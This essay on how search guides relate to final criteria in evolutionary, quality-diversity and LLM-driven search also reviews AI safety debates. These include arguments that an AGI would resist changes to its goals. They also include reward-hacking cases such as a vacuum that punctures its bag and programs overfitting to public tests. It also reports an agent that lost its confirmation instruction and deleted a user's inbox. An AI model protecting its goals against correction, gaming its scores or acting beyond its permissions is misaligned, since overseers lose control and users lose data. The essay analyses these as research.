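Simon and March give a good reason not to settle every goal in advance, since people would be deciding when they know least. But their advice still relies on standards. Suppose a city must choose between a plan that covers all its spare land with a motorway and a plan that leaves half the land empty. Simon's advice favours the second because it keeps alternatives open. Dropping that preference could reverse the ranking, so by the verdict test the preference is part of the final criterion. The planners could apply the same standard for generations without having a final city in mind.

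Someone who treats a goal as a hypothesis needs a way to test it. A person who takes up the violin to find out whether they want to be a musician might judge by how much they enjoy playing. But practice can change what a person enjoys, and there may be no deeper standard that stays the same. If there isn't, that person has no fixed final criterion. This may be true of many people, but it doesn't show that they need changeable values to be inventive.

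### Revised values and better understanding

When someone's judgement changes during a search, they may have changed their final standard or learned more about what satisfies it. One way to tell is to ask whether the outcome would have met the earlier standard, applied with full information. If so, the person now understands an old value better; otherwise, they have revised it.

Suppose a Picbreeder user sets out to breed a butterfly and ends up with a car. If they only wanted an attractive picture for the wall, and would have been delighted with the car had they seen it at the start, their value has not changed. The butterfly was a guess about what they would like. Suppose instead that they wanted the picture for a butterfly calendar, and chose the car because they had stopped caring about the calendar. By their earlier standard, they would have rejected the car however much they knew about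 it, so their value has changed.

Simon's example of wine shows that the test breaks down when its result depends on what counts as full information. A woman who prefers sweet wine spends ten years tasting dry wines and comes to prefer them. If full information ten years earlier meant knowing the wine's ingredients and what experts say about it, she would still have chosen the sweet wine, so she has revised her value. If it also meant knowing how dry wine tastes to an experienced drinker, she would have chosen the dry wine, so she has come to understand her old value better. But she could have learned how it tastes to an experienced drinker only by becoming one.

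We can't tell from her original preference which reading is right. It would help to know how other experiences would have affected her taste. If ten years of drinking fine sweet wines would also have led her to prefer dry ones, that would suggest she had discovered something about her original taste. If those years would have strengthened her preference for sweet wine, two equally experienced versions of her would disagree, and there would be no single informed judge for the test to rely on.

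If she really wanted, from the start, whichever wine she would enjoy most after enough experience, then her final criterion stayed constant. But an observer who attributes that standard to her only in hindsight could explain away any change of values the same way.

### Whether an advanced AI would have a fixed goal

People may revise their values, but an AI need not do the same. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) asked why so many people expect an artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn and act across many domains, to have one goal that never changes.

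nostalgebraist describes the expected design as a "wrapper" around the system's abilities. A single terminal goal controls the outermost loop and decides which abilities to use, and nothing that happens inside the wrapper can alter the goal. Yet the abilities do most of the work, since a wish to maximise paperclips doesn't tell a system how to win at chess. Humans reason across many domains without a wrapper, and they often welcome changes in their goals. nostalgebraist accepts that a system with a wrapper would protect its goal, but points out that this doesn't explain how a system would come to have one.

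The answer matters for safety. nostalgebraist expects any system with a wrapper to be very hard to align with human wishes, but a system without one might have moral doubts and be open to persuasion.

Rob Bensinger replied that a system's goals may be unstable at first and become more stable over time, because stable optimisers tend to be more powerful. He compared an agent with changing goals to a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. As a human, she has reason to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. The woman and the werewolf might also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which would keep them from undoing each other's work.

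Suppose a system wants to build a wall in odd weeks and wants to demolish it in even weeks. After a year, it has made no lasting progress toward either goal. If it could commit to a wall half as long, it might serve both goals better. The system can see the advantage of a stable goal without having one, although the goal it wants to make permanent will change from week to week.

This is a plausible reason for some agents to settle on a goal, but only if they can bind their later selves and want to. Someone who expects to become wiser may prefer to let their later self decide. A later commenter on the post thought a general pull towards fixed goals was almost certainly tiny, if it existed at all. The commenter objected that, by the same argument, humans would be automatically strategic, which they are not, and that what AI systems learn depends heavily on their training data. A defender of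 Bensinger's view could answer that humans cannot rewrite their own motives, while an advanced AI might be able to.

Roger Dearnaley gave the standard argument that a system will protect the goal it already has. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to die. Dearnaley argued that a system that maximises a utility function will likewise always refuse to exchange it for a different one. "Always" is too strong, since changing its goal could sometimes serve the present one, for example by convincing a rival that the system will keep a promise. But a system would usually resist such changes for the reason Dearnaley gave.

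Dearnaley preferred designs that try to learn what humans want. Such a system might be 95% sure that people want it to fetch coffee but see a 5% chance that it has disastrously misunderstood them. It would then investigate by safer means before acting. Its estimate of what people want changes as it learns, but its aim of doing what they want could stay fixed. If so, the changes are improvements in its understanding.

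Quintin Pope rejects the idea of a single fixed goal and expects learning systems to have many values, whose influence depends on the situation and changes with experience. When these values give poor guidance in a new domain, the system may look for a new value consistent with the old ones. Pope's example is a person with ordinary moral values who is choosing a charity. They consider classical utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness they produce, and look for cases where it conflicts with what they already believe. They can then modify it, restrict it to certain questions or reject it. Pope thinks capable learning systems will tend to develop something like this process, which he equates with moral philosophy.

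In this process, each new value must be acceptable under the old ones, so every step may look like better understanding. But a long series of acceptable changes can still lead to an outcome that conflicts with the original values. If each change loses 10% of what the previous values supported, and the losses compound, only about 35% of what the original values supported remains after ten changes. The test for revised values should therefore compare the final outcome with the original values, as well as checking each step.

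Two other replies suggest that AI could seek power without a fixed goal. The commenter TekhneMakre wrote that a mind whose aims kept shifting would still pursue most convergent instrumental goals. Vladimir Nesov hoped that the first general AIs would, like humans, have no clear overall goal, but he expected even such systems to share purposes such as mastering manufacturing.

The discussion relies on arguments and human examples, with no experiments comparing systems with and without fixed goals. Humans show that a system can become very capable without a wrapper, but nostalgebraist does not argue that having one would prevent this. TekhneMakre thinks people discuss fixed goals partly because they are simpler to analyse, and that a mind with a fixed goal could in principle be arbitrarily capable.

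## Choosing a search guide while keeping the final criterion fixed

Someone with a fixed final criterion still has to decide how much it should influence the search. They can apply it only to finished candidates, or also use it to help choose every parent. The methods below are ordered roughly from least influence to most, and none of them changes the criterion.

### Checking finished candidates only

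Plain novelty search selects parents for behaving differently and uses the final criterion only to recognise a solution, so a deceptive criterion can't mislead it. But the search also gets no help from the criterion, even when a candidate is one small change away from success.

Woolley and Stanley repeated the maze experiments, running each method 30 times with the same test for success. Novelty search needed an average of 22,116 evaluations on the medium maze and 33,320 on the hard one. Fitness-based search needed an average of 55,066 on the medium maze and solved the hard one in only 4 of 30 runs.

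### A minimum requirement for parents

Novelty search can waste time exploring irrelevant behaviours, as it did when robots could leave the maze. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, in which candidates must meet a pass-or-fail requirement, the minimal criterion, to reproduce. Candidates that fail get the lowest possible score, and those that pass are scored on novelty as before. The idea comes from biology, where an organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in any way that works. Lehman and Stanley reported that the method solved two maze tasks more consistently than novelty search alone.

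The final criterion influences this search only through a much weaker requirement. In the maze without outer walls, a suitable requirement would be that the robot finishes inside the original boundary. Breeding only from robots that do so should keep most of the search inside the maze, although some of their offspring would still wander out.

A badly chosen requirement can exclude the stepping stones. In the six-cell maze, rejecting every cell that is farther from G than S is would exclude B and C, which are on the only route to G. A requirement can also be so strict that no early candidate passes, which leaves the program with no basis for choosing among them. It is safer to require a property that every useful candidate must have, such as running without crashing, than to require even a low score on the final criterion.

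### Competition between similar candidates

Quality-diversity algorithms let the final criterion compare candidates during the search, but only with others of the same kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple one called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid, in which each cell stands for one kind of candidate, such as tall, light robots. The program then follows these steps:

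1. Generate some random candidates, measure their performance and features, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a varied copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features to find out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse. Otherwise, discard the copy.
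5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out, then return the whole map.

The deceptive three-bit function from earlier shows how this protects stepping stones. Strings score 9 with no ones, 6 with one, 0 with two and 10 with three. The number of ones decides the cell, each variation flips one random bit, and the map starts with only 000. The first flip produces a string with a single one, which scores less than its parent but enters an empty cell. Finding a string with two ones then takes three tries on average, because the program picks the right cell half the time and then flips a useful bit two-thirds of the time.

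The program keeps the new string in its cell even though it scores 0, the worst possible score. To reach 111, the program must pick that cell out of three and flip the string's one remaining zero, which takes nine tries on average. The whole route takes about 13 variations. A program that replaced a parent only with a better child would never leave 000. With only eight strings, random guessing would be faster, at eight tries on average, but it becomes impractical as strings get longer.

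Mouret and Clune repeat Lehman and Stanley's argument for this kind of local competition. If every creature has to compete on speed, butterflies and bacteria must compete with bears and badgers. The fastest bacterium so far will lose to any bear, so the search will discard it, along with whatever might have evolved from it. After the search, the user can still compare the whole map by speed and take the fastest creature.

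In Mouret and Clune's main test, neural networks received an eight-pixel image and had to classify whether both halves contained a pattern of interest. The map's two features were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. They ran each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites beat a standard evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a version of novelty search with local competition on all four of their measures, which included how many cells a method filled and the best performance it found.

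The result for best performance is the most striking, because the standard algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune think it probably did worse because the problem is deceptive. They called their data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments, but the ancestry of the networks fits their explanation. Most networks had a parent from a nearby cell, yet when the researchers traced four of the best ones back to the start, the lines of descent passed through many regions of the map. A search confined to one region would have missed the ancestors in the others.

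A map also helps designers who have a preference but don't know how much weight to give it. Researchers who evolved soft robots wanted to see designs with a stiff, bone-like material, but evolution rarely produced any. A bonus for using it would have changed which robots counted as best, and might have led to robots with far too much of it. If the amount of bone is instead a feature of the map, the user can see the fastest robot at each level of bone and then choose.

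Adding novelty and fitness into one score doesn't protect stepping stones in the same way. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, give an example with four candidates, one of which the program must delete:

| Candidate | Behaviour | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 11 |
| Y | 11 | 10 |
| Z | 21 | 0 |

If the program rescales novelty and fitness to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, it deletes Y. This does little harm, because X behaves almost identically and is fitter. If Z's behaviour is 22 instead of 21, Z becomes the most novel candidate, Y becomes slightly more novel, and W's relative score falls. The program then deletes W, the only candidate at its end of the range. This one-unit change reduces the range that the survivors cover from 21 to 12.

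Meyerson and Miikkulainen call this "spooky action at a distance" and find it in two more elaborate combinations of novelty and fitness. MAP-Elites avoids it because its cells don't move. With cells five units wide, X and Y share a cell, and Z stays in the same cell whether its behaviour is 21 or 22, so W is safe in both cases.

### Returning to a state before exploring from it

A stored stepping stone is useful only if the search can return to it. This is easy for a bit string but harder for an agent that has to play through half a video game to reach the right room. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes two ways agents that earn bonuses for novelty fail to return. In detachment, an agent leaves a promising area and loses track of it because it has already used up the bonuses on the way there. In derailment, the agent tries to go back, but its random exploratory actions knock it off course. If the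 way back takes 100 correct actions and the agent has a 5% chance of error on each, it arrives without an error only about 0.6% of the time.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of interestingly different states and a way to reach each one. It picks a state, returns to it without exploring, and then tries new actions. It adds new kinds of state to the archive. If the agent reaches a known kind of state with a higher score or by a shorter route, the better route replaces the old one. The game's score is the final criterion, and as in MAP-Elites, it decides between similar candidates. *Go-Explore* compares the process to lighting up a house one room at a time, always starting from rooms that are already lit. A second phase trains an agent to repeat the best route reliably, even when the game varies from run to run.

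On Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which rewards are rare, *First return, then explore* (2020) reports scores well above the human world record of 1.2 million. These scores exposed a bug that no earlier program had played well enough to trigger. The software treated passing one million points as a loss of one million, so a run worth 1.1 million would have ranked below one worth 900,000. The researchers fixed the software. Better exploration could not have corrected the bug, because it was in the final criterion.

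### Guides that evolve alongside the solutions

Designers who don't trust any particular guide could let the program search for one. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, evolved 200 maze-robot controllers alongside 200 guides. Each guide consists of two weights between 0 and 1, a and b, and gives a controller the score

a × (1 / distance to the goal) + b × novelty.

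A controller's fitness is the highest score any guide gives it. The guides also compete on novelty, so a guide does well if its weights differ from those of other guides. Regardless of the guides' scores, a robot solves the maze only if it finishes within a distance of two from the goal.

| Method | Runs that solved the first maze | Runs that solved the second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness based on distance to the goal | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
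| Random search | 9 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Novelty search | 322 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| SAFE | 328 of 500 | 17 of 500 |
| Fixed guide with a = b = 0.5 | 307 of 500 | 17 of 500 |

SAFE clearly beat fitness based on distance, but its small lead over novelty search could be due to chance, and a fixed guide did about as well as SAFE. Sipper and colleagues note that SAFE had a harder task because it had to find its guide. They report that the successful guides on the first maze had average weights of 0.85 and 0.99, and conclude that evolution balanced distance and novelty fairly evenly.

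The scoring rule may provide a less interesting explanation for why all three methods did about equally well. A controller gets the highest score that any guide gives it, so the guides with the largest weights always determine the score, whether or not they lead anywhere useful. Novelty also tends to be much larger than 1/distance. A robot 20 cells from the goal with a novelty of 5 can get at most 0.05 points for distance but up to 5 for novelty. SAFE and the fixed guide were therefore probably both selecting mostly for novelty.

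In an earlier version of SAFE, Sipper and colleagues judged each guide by how closely its scores tracked distance to the goal. The robots still got stuck in the same dead ends, because the program was now using that misleading measure to choose guides instead of robots. A better test would be whether the candidates a guide favours eventually lead to solutions, but that test takes much longer.

### Language models that write the candidates

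The methods described so far vary candidates mostly blindly and may have to test tens of thousands of them. Newer systems use large language models to propose changes to computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of the same name. The user provides a starting program and an evaluation function, which gives each candidate one or more scores. The system puts a program from its database into a prompt, along with other earlier programs and their scores. A language model suggests edits, the evaluation function scores the result, and the new program goes into the database.

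The final criterion has more influence here than in MAP-Elites. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model works from some of the better-performing programs and can also read their scores. But the database is partly modelled on MAP-Elites and on "island" methods, which keep several populations apart so that one good program can't take over all of them. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, uses such a database. Each island has a grid that sorts programs by their length and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or if the program already there has a lower target score. From time to time, the best programs on each island migrate to neighbouring islands.

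The evaluation function stays the same throughout a run. According to *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used AlphaEvolve, it is crucial that the system can change only the marked part of the program and not the code that scores it.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% and improved on it on about 20%.

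The matrix problems show how a score can include information meant only for the search. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that look for multiplication algorithms, and its evaluation function recorded the fewest multiplications each program achieved and how often it achieved them from different random starting points. A mathematician needs to find the 48-multiplication algorithm only once, but the second number helps guide the search because a program that often finds good algorithms is a better parent than one that succeeded by luck. The evaluation also rounded the numbers in each algorithm to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the algorithm was exactly right.

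Novikov and colleagues also say that optimising for several metrics often improves results on the one metric that matters. They suggest that programs that excel in different ways have different structures, and that showing the language model these varied programs leads it to more varied ideas. This is the stepping-stone argument in a new setting, and it is plausible. But they give no figures to support the claim, and they qualify the explanation with "perhaps".

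Google Cloud's later *Multi-objective optimization* is more cautious. It recommends at most three to five metrics, because with too many, almost every program is the best at something and the search spends its time on trivial or noisy differences. It also warns that giving AlphaEvolve separate scores for five benchmarks can make programs overfit to some of them, whereas giving it only the total worked better on new benchmarks. Extra metrics can therefore help or harm the search, and their effect on the target has to be measured.

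An extra metric can also change the criterion if it gets too much weight. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* uses the example of a program that plays matches. The number of wins is a poor guide, because many programs tie, so the advice is to add a bonus for points:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible).

If w is less than 1, the bonus can never make up for a lost match. With w = 0.5, a program that wins three matches can score at most 3.5, while any program with four wins scores at least 4. With w = 2, the program with three wins could score 5 and outscore a program with four wins and few points. Even when w is small, the bonus decides between programs with the same number of wins. If points don't matter, the programmer can use the bonus to select parents and leave it out of the final choice.

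Users may need several attempts to write down what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions. The evaluation function stayed fixed during each run, but the experts revised it between runs. If they had always wanted valid solutions and the old score let invalid ones through, they were correcting the program's criterion to match their own.

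Evidence on what these systems do during a search is only starting to appear. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 100-iteration runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

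The winning programs were also only a few steps from the start. Half had at most about four generations of ancestors on programming-contest problems and about six on mathematical ones. The stepping-stone argument is strongest for routes with many steps, so these runs are a weak test of it. Longer routes do occur; for example, AlphaEvolve's changes to its matrix program took 15 mutations.

The contest problems also allowed a check on the guide, because the systems saw only a public score during the search, and Pelleriti and colleagues later scored the programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. The private tests are much closer to what a user wants, so a user should keep some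 tests out of the search and use them to choose the final program.

Comparisons between whole systems are weaker evidence about which guide works best. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But the systems differ in several ways, so the prompts or the way they combine programs could explain the result.

### Agents that improve themselves

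Some systems search for better versions of the agent that does the searching. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which starts with a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading and editing software). The system picks an agent from its archive and has it change its own code. The new agent then attempts problems from a coding benchmark. If it can still edit code, it meets a minimal criterion and joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

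Weaker agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score now may make a larger improvement possible later. For example, a new tool for editing files might cause errors until a later change fixes them. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% during the search. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, improved much less. The comparison between the two versions still shows what the archive contributed, even though current coding agents are far better than these were.

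The Darwin Gödel Machine still favours parents with high scores of their own. Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues argued that an agent's own score can be a poor sign of how good its descendants will be. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore estimates an agent's promise by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants.

| | Own results | Descendants' results | Pooled results |
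|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 14 of 40 | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 26 of 40 | 30 of 50, or 60% |

In this invented example, A is the better agent, but B produces better descendants. Choosing the next parent by the agents' own scores would favour A, while choosing by the pooled results would favour B. If the search stopped now and had to return one of the two, it should still return A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the pooled results to decide which agents to develop and an agent's own performance to choose the final one, so its guide and its criterion can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

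The pooled figure is an average, but what matters is how good the best descendant will be. A line with one brilliant agent and many failures would look worse than a line of mediocre agents. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that their system beat the Darwin Gödel Machine on two coding benchmarks and used less computing time. Some of the time saved may come from the system's ability to test an agent on a few problems at a time instead of running a full set of tests at once.

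### Which guide to use

The table suggests where to start. A search can combine several of these methods or switch between them.

| Situation | Guide to try first |
|---|---|
| Many outcomes would be acceptable, and checks are cheap | Novelty search, with a check on finished candidates |
| Behaviour space has large regions that are plainly useless | Novelty search with a minimal criterion |
| Few outcomes would be acceptable, but a few important features are known | MAP-Elites, then target-following from the best candidates |
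| Promising states are hard to reach a second time | Go-Explore |
| Each check is expensive | Cheap early tests, or a language model that proposes fewer and better candidates |
| Someone can recognise promising candidates | That person's choices, with novelty search to supply the options |
| No one can recognise them, but records of their descendants exist | An estimate based on the descendants' results |

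Undirected search has to find an acceptable outcome by luck, so a narrow criterion should influence the search more than a broad one, at least once the search has found something close. Woolley and Stanley likewise recommend ordinary fitness-based search for perfecting a behaviour once the search has passed the deceptive part of the problem.

A method can be ruled out by how much computing time each check takes. Novelty search needed about 33,000 evaluations on the hard maze. If each took one second, the search would take just over nine hours. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At 100 hours per evaluation, the same novelty search would take 3.3 million hours of computing. AlphaEvolve can use such long checks because it needs only thousands of suggestions from its language models, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system, used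 millions.

Testing candidates in stages reduces the work further. If a quick test takes 1 unit of work, a full test takes 100 and only a tenth of candidates pass the quick one, then testing 1,000 candidates takes 11,000 units instead of 100,000. However, the quick test is then a minimal criterion, and a badly chosen one will reject stepping stones.

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations. They propose reducing this number by using what the best candidates in different cells have in common. For example, a robot's best designs for different tasks may share most of their underlying description, and new candidates that also share it are more likely to be good.

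Even a bounded behaviour space can be too large to explore. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out that the number of cells in a MAP-Elites grid grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million, so 33,000 evaluations could fill at most about 3% of the larger grid. Their version of the algorithm keeps the map manageable by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions, however many features there are. But each region then contains more varied candidates, so a stepping stone is more likely to be replaced by a quite different candidate.

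To test whether people can recognise a useful stepping stone, Woolley and Stanley let them guide the search through the mazes. Six users, all familiar with evolutionary algorithms, looked at the paths of 12 robots at a time and picked the promising ones. They could then breed from those robots directly, run a short novelty search from them or optimise them for fitness. The users solved the hard maze in 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone, and made only about 32 choices per run.

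The users had an advantage because they could see the whole maze. To find out how much this mattered, Woolley and Stanley also rewarded robots for passing invisible waypoints along the correct route. Dead ends then no longer attracted the search, but it still needed 26,954 evaluations. Woolley and Stanley argue that people notice things that are hard to put in a score. For example, a robot that loops back on itself before taking the right turn may be a bad parent even though it has got further than the others. People may be worse at this outside mazes, where they can't always see which steps lead to the goal. Nobody who saw a vacuum tube in 1910 could have seen that it was a step towards a computer.

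## How the separation fails and how the failure shows

When a search isn't guided by its target, its final criterion may have little influence for thousands of rounds, so a fault in the criterion, or in how people apply it, can go unnoticed during that time.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can diverge. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for, including things they may never write down, such as nobody getting hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm applies. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have agent incentives, which are whatever they in effect pursue.

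The ideal objective is the experimenter's final criterion, and the explicit incentives usually act as the search guide. In an ordinary search, the explicit incentives are a direct translation of the ideal objective. In an open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed target, they are closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something the experimenter wants. Ecoffet and colleagues think this may make open-ended search harder to control.

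### When a guide is reported as success

Suppose a laboratory looks for antibiotics by novelty search and tests some of its compounds on bacteria every few months. Novelty scores are available daily, so they go into the weekly report. After a year, the funders are comparing laboratories by these scores, and someone cancels the slow bacterial tests to save money. The laboratory would now rank a year with 500 unusual compounds and no drug above a year with 300 unusual compounds and a drug. By the verdict test, novelty has become its final criterion, although nobody decided that it should.

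Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. The amount of dirt collected is a sensible guide to how clean the floor is, so someone who saw only that number would think the machine was excellent.

When this failure occurs, no independent check of outcomes remains. A team can look for it by asking what result would make them call a high-scoring run a failure. In the hard maze, a run failed if no robot finished within five units of the goal. The laboratory that cancelled its bacterial tests has no such criterion.

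To prevent this, the team can choose a check on outcomes before the search starts, keep it out of selection, and have someone with no stake in the guide apply it. The private tests that exposed overfitting on the programming-contest problems worked this way.

A check stays independent only while nobody uses it to guide the search. If a team runs 20 searches and keeps the one that does best on the private tests, those tests have helped select the winner and can't be used as an independent check on it. Some outcomes also come too late to use. Nobody can know this year whether a line of basic research will matter in thirty years, so a team may have only an intermediate score to report. It can still say that the score is a guide for the search and doesn't show that the research has succeeded.

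### How a wide search selects the errors in its check

Even a genuine check of outcomes has measurement error. A candidate can come first because it is good or because its score is too high. The more candidates a search submits, the larger the error it is likely to find in a candidate's favor.

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 10 normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10 candidates scores about 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.2, on average. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is value, and the winner's true value is about 1.1.

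With 1,000 candidates, the best is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. It scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The wider search found a better candidate, but the score now overstates the candidate's value by 2.3 instead of 1.1. A perfect check would have picked a candidate worth about 3.2.

In this model, a wider search always raises the winner's true value. This changes if large errors are more common than under the bell curve. Suppose each candidate also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the check, and that those which do score 10 but are worth 0 on average.

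| Candidates tested | Best score, no flaw | Winner's true value, no flaw | Winner's true value, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The chance that a search includes a candidate that exploits the flaw rises from 1% with 10 candidates to 63% with 1,000. Beyond a certain point, testing more candidates makes the result worse, even though the winning score keeps going up. Novelty search may be especially prone to this problem because it looks for unusual candidates, while people usually test a check on ordinary ones.

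Measuring the winner again reveals the problem. In the model without the flaw, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.6, but it would average only 2.3 on a second test with new errors. If a team sees such a drop, and the drop grows as the search gets wider, the team is selecting for measurement errors.

The team can reduce the loss by measuring again before it chooses. If it averages two independent measurements of each of the 1,000 candidates, the winner's true value rises from 2.3 to about 2.6. It can save work by remeasuring only the candidates that scored highest the first time.

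A second measurement helps only if its errors are independent of those in the first. Two tests written by the same programmer, or two runs of the same simulator, may share a flaw, and then the scores will agree even though both are wrong. The scoring bug in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, would have given the same wrong total on every replay.

### Costs on the way to the result

Both kinds of check apply only to finished outcomes. Two searches could find the same drug even though one used only cells in dishes and twelve volunteers died in the other. A standard based only on the drug would rank them equally, but hardly anyone would. Terminal values can cover everything that happens during a search, including the trials that led nowhere. The final criterion then has to rank whole histories, not just end products.

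A rule against fatal trials changes which of the two searches is better, so it belongs to the final criterion under the verdict test. But it has to apply during the search, because rejecting the drug afterwards would not save the people killed in the trials. Leaving all judgement to the end is safe only if the trials do no harm, as in a simulated maze.

A minimal criterion can't protect the search from harmful trials, because it stops a candidate from reproducing only after the program has tested it. If the candidate is a controller that makes a robot break its own arm, the arm is already broken by then. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how a search can find good candidates "without ever evaluating catastrophic ones". They suggest a simple benchmark in which novelty search must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. In a harder version, MAP-Elites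 receives a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones, and must find excellent candidates for the first list without ever finding a high-scoring candidate for the second.

Small risks add up in a long search. If each of novelty search's 33,000 or so trials on the hard maze had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the search would have about a 28% chance of causing at least one. A screen that examined candidates before they were tried and stopped 99% of the disastrous ones would reduce this to about 0.3%. But a screen relies on what people already know, and novelty search favours candidates unlike the known ones.

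Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) state this difficulty formally in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They use the definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which calls a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if, when the observer stops learning, there will always be later products that are harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of them helps the observer predict later ones. Sheth and colleagues infer that nobody can certify such a system once and for all, because the products that pass today may not represent the risks of later ones.

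That is a good argument against a single inspection at the start. It applies less to inspectors who keep learning, since by the same definition their predictions improve. An unpredictable product also isn't necessarily dangerous, since a system could keep surprising people with new melodies forever.

Sheth and colleagues also point out that a system becomes harder to predict when its designer drops target-following. Observers can at least expect a system that maximises a fixed reward to do things that earn a high reward, but they have no such basis for predicting a search for novelty. The success rates in the maze experiments don't measure this loss of predictability.

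An earlier version of their paper, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), claims that an open-ended system can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once. In its examples, drug discovery would have to go slowly, games could accept more risk, and self-driving vehicles could do without much novelty. The claim rests on examples like these, not on measurements. Simulation may reduce the trade-off, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* suggests borrowing two methods from reinforcement learning: safe exploration, which avoids harmful actions during learning, and impact regularisation, which discourages large side effects.

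Simulation postpones part of the danger until someone uses the result in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from this step. They propose rehearsing it inexpensively by training agents in one simulator and then testing them in a more accurate one.

The winner's score doesn't reflect harm done along the way, so someone also has to examine the discarded trials and their side effects. The constraints also have to last as long as the search does. Sheth and colleagues repeat a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent whose user had told it to ask before acting on their email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed its contents and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. This is a single second-hand report, and the agent was doing a chore, not running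 an open-ended search. But if the email account had required confirmation for every deletion, the constraint would have stayed in force even after the agent lost the instruction.

Stricter constraints can also block stepping stones. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society in which scientists study and share whatever they like with one in which a central agency controls their work. The first may publish better ways to make weapons, and the second may make little progress. They offer few confident recommendations. In their examples from animal breeding, breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

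### The same output from a different structure

A finished outcome can pass every check and still have faults that appear only when someone tries to build on it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of neural networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, and the researchers rearranged it into standard layers without changing what it computes. The other had the same layered design but started with random weights, and they trained it by gradient descent to give every pixel the right colour. For the picture of a skull, the two networks' images were effectively identical.

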